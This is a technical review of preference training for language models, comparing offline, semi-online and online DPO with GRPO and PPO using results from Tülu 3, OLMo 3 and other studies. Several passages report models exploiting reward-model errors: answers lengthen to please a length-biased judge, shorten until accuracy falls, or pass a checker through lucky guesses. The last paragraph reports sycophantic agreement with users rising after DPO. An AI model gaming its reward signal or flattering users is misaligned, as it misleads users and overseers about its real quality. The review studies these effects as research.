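Online training doesn't always bring a clear gain. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues that found little advantage when the answers the reward model scores highest already lie within the range of the offline data, since the model then has less need to explore. Competition mathematics is often the opposite case, because a model that fails most problems starts with few good solutions to learn from.

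### The same comparison with an answer checker

Lanchantin and colleagues made a similar comparison on mathematics, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection that includes many competition problems. They varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. The table shows accuracy, with standard errors in brackets, on Math500 (500 problems from MATH), held-out NuminaMath problems, and AMC23 (a small set of competition problems).

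| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) | 23.7% (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) | 28.8% (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) | 35.1% (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) | 31.4% (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) | 33.6% (5.1) |

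Offline DPO improved the model on all three tests. On Math500 it gained 6.3 points, a little over half of online DPO's 11.3, and on NuminaMath it gained slightly less than half as much as online DPO.

The results for semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO are too close to rank. The standard errors cover only the randomness in sampling answers from a finished model, and results might vary more between training runs. The table still supports the conclusion that DPO can match GRPO on these problems when it trains on recent answers, including answers up to 100 updates old. This agrees with the finding that light shuffling is harmless.

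The comparison with offline DPO is confounded because the reference model changed as well as the samples. It stayed fixed in the offline run, but in the semi-online and online runs, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced it with the current model whenever they refreshed the model that wrote the answers. At s = 1 this happens at every update, so both implicit rewards are zero at the start of each update and nothing in the loss pulls the model back towards its starting point. Some of the five-point gap on Math500 could come from this weaker constraint. GRPO kept the original reference model but was also only weakly constrained, with a β of 0.001. In Xu and colleagues' PPO runs on code, letting the reference model follow the trained one raised the introductory score by about two points.

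Researchers could separate the two effects by refreshing the reference model in an offline run while keeping the answers fixed. The reverse test, which keeps the reference fixed in an online run, is harder to interpret because it made training on mathematics prone to collapse.

The runs also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and the prompt didn't ask for separate reasoning before the answer. Models trained to reason at length can write solutions many times longer, and pairs of long solutions lose their influence on DPO training after much smaller changes per token. With β = 0.1, a pair has lost almost all its influence once the margin reaches 4.6. Two solutions of 300 tokens reach that margin when each token's probability rises by about 8% in the chosen solution and falls by about 8% in the rejected one. For two solutions of 20,000 tokens, changes of about 0.1% are enough. A fixed reference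 model could therefore stop DPO from learning much from long solutions, while refreshing it often would restore each pair's influence. This argument rests on arithmetic from the loss, and the runs on short answers can't confirm it.

### Open-ended requests

In the chat experiments, the reference model stayed fixed in every run, so this confound is absent. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same starting model on 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, with an 8B reward model as the judge. They then tested it on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4o was the judge for the scores below.

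| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper labels some of these scores differently in two of its tables. The labels above are the ones that fit the way each benchmark reports its errors.)

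Fresh answers mattered even more on AlpacaEval 2 than on mathematics. Offline DPO gained 7.4 points and online DPO gained 30.8. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the order was the same, but offline DPO did better, rising from 27.3 to 53.2 while online DPO reached 83.1. The choice of judge therefore strongly affects the size of the gap. GRPO beat online DPO only on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o.

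The amount of data also differed. Each run had 1,500 updates with 32 prompts in each, so every prompt came up about 48 times. Online DPO generates new answers each time, while offline DPO reuses the same pair, so online DPO trained on up to 48 times as many different pairs. The team chose the best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which limits the harm from repetition but doesn't add variety. A fairer offline run would use 48,000 pairs that the starting model had generated in advance.

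Training also tolerated less delay on chat than on mathematics. With the chat settings, it was too unstable at s = 100, where the model would have gone through all the prompts about three times between refreshes.

### How online DPO and GRPO come to resemble each other

Once both methods use fresh answers, the similar scores have a mathematical explanation. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, show that GRPO also works by contrasting right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a checker marks a fraction p of a group as right. If we leave out clipping, the KL penalty and adjustments for length, the GRPO update for that problem is

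√(p(1 − p)) · (average gradient over right answers − average gradient over wrong answers),

where each gradient is the direction that makes an answer more likely. If 16 of 64 answers are right, the factor in front is 0.43. For a single pair, the DPO update is

β · σ(−margin) · (gradient of the chosen answer − gradient of the rejected answer).

Both updates make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, and they differ only in how much weight they give each contrast between a right and a wrong answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result for tasks in which a model acts over several turns.

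GRPO with a group of two answers is an online form of pairwise training. If one answer is right and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1. Otherwise both advantages are zero, and the pair provides no training signal. Online DPO makes the same kind of update if the reference model is refreshed at every step, because the implicit reward margin is then always zero and the gradient weight is always β/2.

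If the contrast between answers accounts for most of GRPO's benefit, large groups should be unnecessary. Wu and colleagues report that GRPO with two answers per problem kept 98.1% of the performance it had with 16, in 21% of the training time. Lanchantin and colleagues found a slightly larger effect of group size. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four answers per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. The difference between four and eight is less than twice the standard error of either score, so the two papers don't clearly disagree.

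Lanchantin and colleagues also tried changing DPO by pairing every right answer in a group with every wrong one and averaging the losses. This did not substantially change the results compared with using one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss to the averaged loss made no difference either.

The weights can still matter for hard problems. With large groups, GRPO gives a problem the model solves 1% of the time about a fifth of the weight of one it solves half the time. With groups of two, the harder problem gets about a twenty-fifth on average, because both answers in most pairs are wrong. A model trained on very hard problems could therefore learn more slowly from small groups, although a small average loss across benchmarks might hide this.

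The resemblance doesn't extend to offline DPO. Its gradient has the same form, but the answers come from an earlier version of the model, so the update no longer contrasts the current model's correct answers with its incorrect ones. The update's weight also shrinks as the model moves away from the reference. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between the methods mainly to whether training is online or offline.

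### Iterative DPO for reasoning

Many developers use a few long rounds instead of refreshing the model every few updates. Pang and colleagues trained this way with an added imitation term, and most of their gain on GSM8K came in the first of four rounds.

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this approach as an alternative to reinforcement learning that uses less compute. One round improved Qwen 2.5 7B but barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, so the benefit depends on the starting model as well as the method. The final model averaged 48.2 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.8, 47.7 and 47.0 for three other models. These close scores suggest that iterative DPO can compete, but they are weaker evidence than Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, where every method started from the same model.

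Differences in the amount of training also complicate such comparisons. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) compares PPO trained on 400,000 problems with eight rounds of iterative DPO. Each round used 20,000 randomly chosen problems, so DPO used at most 160,000 different problems. A lead for PPO could therefore come from the extra problems, while a tie would favour DPO.

Rounds have no agreed length. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) splits about 790,000 mathematics problems into parts of around 160,000 and samples new solutions for each part, because covering all the problems in one round makes the model's drift harder to control. With a smaller set, it uses every problem in each round and stops when scores no longer improve. For code, it adds new problems each round and mixes them with the old ones.

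Developers can also sample more solutions per problem within a round, which finds correct solutions to harder problems. But the returns diminish, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found for iterative DPO on mathematics. Sampling more solutions also produces more false positives, which are wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

Suppose a model can't solve a problem but guesses the final answer 2% of the time. The chance of at least one lucky guess is about 8% with four samples, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. DPO would then use the lucky guess as the chosen solution and train the model to repeat its faulty reasoning. Rao and colleagues report that their own method, PACE, matched or exceeded iterative DPO with 16 samples per problem while using about a fifth of the compute. PACE was also more robust when they corrupted 20% of the labels.

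Online sampling doesn't remove this problem, because the checker makes the same mistake on new answers. GRPO may magnify it. If one answer in a group of 16 passes, that answer gets an advantage of 3.9, whether the model reasoned correctly or guessed.

### Why iterative DPO failed on code

Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO made Code Llama worse at programming contests, while semi-online DPO improved Llama 3.1 on mathematics. The two experiments differ in at least four ways, and no one has varied these one at a time.

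| | Code Llama on contest problems | Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | Five programs per problem, then one pass of training | New answers at least every 100 updates |
| When every answer is wrong | Use a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer | Skip the problem |
| Difficulty | The model fails most problems, even with five attempts | The model solves 47% of Math500 with one attempt |
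| Starting model | Code Llama after SFT | A newer model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions |

If all the programs for APPS came from the SFT model before the single pass began, the run was close to offline DPO. More rounds of sampling would probably have helped. But Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run also used answers sampled before training, and it still improved the model by 6.3 points on Math500. Too few rounds could explain a smaller gain on code, but something else must have made the model worse.

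**Borrowed solutions.** The evidence for this explanation is the most indirect. Tang and colleagues found that offline training works poorly when neither answer in a pair comes from the starting model, as in the CodeContests run that fell to zero. On APPS, though, the rejected programs came from the model, so only the chosen program in each mixed pair was unfamiliar. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, such pairs brought almost no gain on mathematics but did little damage. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's solution to the model's own correct ones, and plain DPO still improved accuracy. Borrowed solutions may do more harm when they make up most of the chosen answers, as they probably did on the harder contest problems.

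Oh and colleagues improved two newer models on coding benchmarks by using DPO on the models' own programs, so code itself isn't the obstacle. But contest problems may still be too hard. When a model rarely writes a correct program, its answers yield few pairs for DPO, mostly from the easiest problems. PPO had the same difficulty, but it generated new programs in each of its 16 passes and so had more chances to find correct ones.

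**Starting model.** Newer models write more correct solutions, and perhaps more varied ones, before DPO begins. Tu and colleagues found a contrast between Qwen and Llama that shows this can matter on mathematics. Nobody has repeated the Code Llama experiment with a newer model and the same pairs, so whether the starting model matters for the failure on code is untested.

Training stability may also have played a part. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge. They reduced this by raising epsilon, a constant in Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each weight's update. Adam divides a weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so even a tiny, noisy gradient can cause a full-sized update. Adding epsilon to the divisor shrinks such updates. On mathematics they set it to 0.0001, ten thousand times the value in their main chat runs. DPO is particularly prone to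 this problem because its gradients become small as margins widen.

The simplest experiment would keep Code Llama and the contest problems but skip every problem for which the model wrote no correct program. If accuracy still fell, solutions the model did not write could not be the cause. A second run could then sample new programs from the model every 100 updates.

### What online sampling leaves unsolved

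Fresh samples don't prevent a model from exploiting errors in the proxy that judges its answers. Tang and colleagues found that in their online runs, the proxy became less accurate as the language model's answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on. They say this partly explains why the win rate eventually fell. More samples don't help, because the same proxy labels them.

The same problem appeared in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, where the reward model gave longer answers higher scores and the model's answers grew longer during online and semi-online training. They chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward, which selects a better model but doesn't stop the growth. After online DPO, the 8B model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while the 70B version of Llama 3.1 scored 43.5 without this training. On Arena-Hard, the 70B model still led by 56.4 to 50.4. These chat scores call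 for some caution, because the small model had probably learned to score well with this kind of judge as well as to write better answers.

On mathematics, answers could also become too short. At the start of training, the model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, perhaps because easy problems need fewer steps, so the chosen solutions in the pairs tended to be shorter. With a fixed reference model, online DPO sometimes kept shortening its answers until accuracy on held-out problems fell. When the team refreshed the reference model, training was stable and the answers gradually grew longer. The checker's labels were accurate throughout, so accurate labels alone don't prevent this kind of shortcut.

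Another problem is entropy collapse. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, fell sharply during online and semi-online training on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO. A model with very low entropy writes almost the same solution each time, so its answers to a problem are usually all correct or all wrong, and neither method can learn from them. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for entropy at four strengths but couldn't keep entropy stable. Offline DPO showed no collapse, but they measured entropy on the training answers, which in an offline run come from the starting model, so the trained model may have lost variety without their measurement detecting it.

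Entropy fell less on chat, and Lanchantin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The tasks differ, and the reward model scores each answer on a continuous scale, so there is nearly always a best and a worst answer, and there may be less pressure towards a single way of answering.

Fresh answers help only with what the judge measures. The table shows the results when the team trained the same 8B model with online DPO on mathematics, chat, or both. The chat scores again come from GPT-4o.

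| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training only on chat lowered Math500 accuracy by 12.4 points, even though every training answer came from the current model. Online sampling therefore doesn't protect an ability that the training leaves out. The loss resembles those on GSM8K in the SimPO experiments, which used offline training. Part of the Math500 drop could again come from formatting, since the mathematics prompt specifies a fixed form for the final answer and a model trained only on chat may follow that instruction less often.

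Training on mathematics first didn't protect the model's mathematical ability either. After a later stage of chat training, the model scored 33.3% on Math500, slightly less than the model trained on chat alone. When chat training came first, the model recovered most of its mathematical ability during the mathematics stage and also improved on chat. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and code, which would explain why training with a checker raised those scores too.

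Training on mathematics and chat together avoided most of the loss. The model came within 1.4 points of the mathematics-only run on Math500 and beat the chat-only run on both chat benchmarks. This needs a checker for the mathematics and a reward model for the chat, and the reward model is still biased towards longer answers.

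## How developers combine DPO with reinforcement learning

Developers can train a model with both DPO and reinforcement learning, one after the other. A few have published their models' scores after each stage. These scores give some idea of whether DPO's weaknesses matter in practice, when developers choose the data carefully and can stop a run that is going wrong.

### Tülu 3

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published an influential early recipe, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and trained each with SFT, then offline DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards.

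The 8B model's DPO stage used about 271,000 preference pairs. For each prompt, four models from a varied pool wrote answers and GPT-4o rated them. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one, and a randomly picked lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Some pairs included an answer from the SFT model itself, which improved the results. The reinforcement learning stage used about 30,000 prompts. Half were training problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs.

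| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| 8B | MATH | 31.5% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| 70B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 70B | MATH | 53.7% | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| 405B | GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| 405B | MATH | 63.4% | 59.9% | 67.3% |

DPO raised five of the six scores. The exception was the 405B model's MATH score, which fell 3.5 points and then rose 7.4 with reinforcement learning. A later stage that trains the same ability can reverse a drop during DPO. The 8B model also lost 2.3 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and did not recover them in reinforcement learning, where the prompts contained no programming problems.

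On MATH, the 8B model gained 10.5 points from DPO and 1.7 from reinforcement learning, but these gains aren't a fair comparison of the two methods. DPO came first, when improvement was easier, and its preference pairs drew on much larger models and on GPT-4o's judgement. Reinforcement learning relied only on a checker, but it ran for 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO. Lambert and colleagues also chose the final 8B checkpoint for its results on MATH and IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, which slightly inflates the scores in the last column. The table shows that DPO can improve mathematical performance at this point in the sequence. Testing whether it could match reinforcement learning would require two runs with the same starting model, prompts and compute.

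Lambert and colleagues used DPO in the second stage partly because it took less compute. They also tried PPO with a reward model there. Without much tuning, PPO scored slightly below DPO on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about four hours on one for DPO. They accept that more tuning might have improved PPO, but decided to use it mainly where a program could check the answers.

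### Learning from the difference between two models

The Tülu 3 recipe assumes that chosen answers should come from strong models. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two answers can matter more than the strength of the model that wrote the chosen one. If the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, a model may learn the direction of improvement and surpass the quality of both, even if it could already write better answers than either.

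Their simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 per answer on average before training.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the three headings in its examples, but DPO pushed it far past them, until it was turning almost every word into a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it is also an extreme case of over-optimisation, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit.

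The gains were much smaller when the difference was in general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and its scores on MATH and GSM8K each rose by half a point. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

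A larger experiment kept the Tülu 3 prompts and the 8B SFT model but replaced the preference pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge to check which was better. The trained model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks without the roughly $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answers must not be much worse than what the model already writes. Above that level, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

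### Reasoning scores in OLMo 3

The Allen Institute used this idea, which it calls delta learning, in OLMo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of each model. Think models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. For the Think models, Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

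Ettinger and colleagues turned to these pairs because further SFT had stopped helping. A 7B development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on the chosen answers lowered this average to 64.5, whereas DPO with the same chosen answers raised it to 72.9. Qwen 3 32B averaged 83.2 and was much stronger than the model in training, so this case differs slightly from the one Geng and colleagues studied.

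The Instruct models also learned from pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and here too the contrast between the two answers mattered. The first set of pairs, with answers written by newer and better models, did no better than the data from OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that both answers in each pair were too good. When they always included answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4. Pairs based only on model size gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds gave 60.4.

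The table shows scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 57.9 → 60.6 → 66.5 | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Think 32B | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 70.5 → 74.5 → 76.0 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 |
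| Instruct 7B | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 18.0 → 28.4 → 32.9 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 |
| Instruct 32B | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 30.6 → 51.1 → 61.7 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |

DPO raised 14 of the 16 scores, on code as well as mathematics. The two drops, on MATH for Think 7B and on LiveCodeBench for Instruct 7B, are several times larger than the usual variation between repeated tests of one model. Reinforcement learning then raised both scores above their levels before DPO.

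Some of the Instruct models' large gains may not be new ability. Their SFT stage began from the Think model, which scored 57.6 on AIME 2025 at 7B, yet the Instruct model scored only 7.2 after SFT. DPO may have partly restored a habit of working through problems at length. In the length experiments, limiting the growth in answer length during DPO lowered scores on MATH and AIME, which fits this explanation.

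OLMo 3's success is surprising because similarly mismatched pairs had ruined Code Llama and made a 13B Baichuan 2 model worse at mathematics. Neither answer in OLMo 3's pairs came from the model in training, and the rejected answers came from a far weaker one. One possible reason it succeeded is that OLMo 3 Think had already learned to imitate a great deal of reasoning by QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, so the chosen answers may have resembled its own. Ettinger and colleagues also tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and kept the best results, which would have excluded runs that failed badly.

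Even with this recipe, preference pairs on a subject didn't always improve a model's performance on it. Adding more code prompts to OLMo 3's preference data lowered its coding scores. In the Tülu 3 experiments, pairs written specially for mathematics and code didn't help with either.

### Skipping the DPO stage

Reinforcement learning might have reached the same final scores without DPO, so a table of scores after each training stage can't show whether DPO was needed. To test this on the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT model and the DPO model.

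| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| All three stages | 73.2 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 73.4 | 74.1 |

Skipping DPO lowered the average score by 2.2 points. About a third of that drop came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA scores vary more than scores on the other benchmarks, and each model was evaluated only once. Without GPQA, the average drop is 1.6 points. Skipping DPO made almost no difference on ZebraLogic.

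DPO alone also beat reinforcement learning alone by 0.8 points, but the comparison wasn't on equal terms. DPO used a 32B model's answers, and 1,000 steps may have been too few for reinforcement learning. When the team extended the 32B Think model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and performance was still improving when they ran out of compute. A fairer test of the DPO stage would use the compute saved by skipping DPO to give the SFT model a longer run of reinforcement learning.

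Scores during training suggest that DPO's head start shrinks on tasks that reinforcement learning targets directly. The run from the SFT model caught up with the run from the DPO model on OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, and nearly did so on AIME 2025. On AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning brought little improvement, the DPO model kept its lead. Lambert and colleagues had found something similar with GSM8K, where both starting models reached the same reward on training problems. However, the SFT model had to move further from its starting point to do so, and the stronger starting model usually did better on the test.

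DPO could also help reinforcement learning by giving it more correct answers to learn from. When Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model still solved more problems than the SFT model. This should leave GRPO with fewer problems where every attempt fails and provides no training signal.

Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent open reasoning models had left out preference training, which developers had seen mainly as a way to match human preferences. OpenThoughts3 and s1 used only SFT, while SmolLM3 used SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which trains agents to carry out research tasks, goes straight from SFT to GRPO, with language models judging the results. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a small model for statistics, tried GRPO first, switched to DPO as the simpler method, and then fine-tuned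 its best DPO model in a final stage. Developers can therefore build a reasoning model without DPO, but these examples aren't enough to establish which order of training works best.

### Stopping before the model gets worse

Developers treat over-optimisation as a routine risk in their published recipes. Ettinger and colleagues trained on different numbers of size-based pairs and found that scores on ZebraLogic and AlpacaEval improved up to about 75,000–100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the other two began to drop, so no single stopping point suits every task. The team therefore tuned the amount of data along with the learning rate, and made only one pass through the data.

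In Tülu 3's tuning runs, which used UltraFeedback and an early SFT model, one pass over the data raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while three passes with the same learning rate and β lowered it to 53.4. Reducing β from 5 to 2 in a three-pass run lowered it further, to 46.8. Good settings also vary between base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which follows the same three stages, reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama models in Tülu 3.

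Those Tülu 3 runs used length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens to reduce length bias. Lambert and colleagues chose this loss because it was the only one they tried that improved on the SFT model. Standard DPO scored 55.2, but they ran it only for three passes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the normalisation.

Dividing by length also changes the meaning of β. For two answers of 50 tokens each, β = 5 with normalisation is equivalent to β = 0.1 without it. For answers of 500 tokens, it is equivalent to β = 0.01, a setting at which standard DPO over-optimised on summaries. The normalised loss removes one incentive to write longer answers but allows more drift on answers that are already long, so stopping early matters more.

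For OLMo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the pairs instead. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. In the chat and multi-turn data, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The filtering lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model was better after reinforcement learning, and most scores improved more steadily during that stage. They suggest that shorter answers let the 7B model make better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

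Limiting length doesn't control the other ways a large model's answers differ from a small one's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the size-based pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged ones. As with the bold headings, DPO can amplify a consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers whether or not the developer wanted it, and mathematics scores after each stage would not reveal the change.
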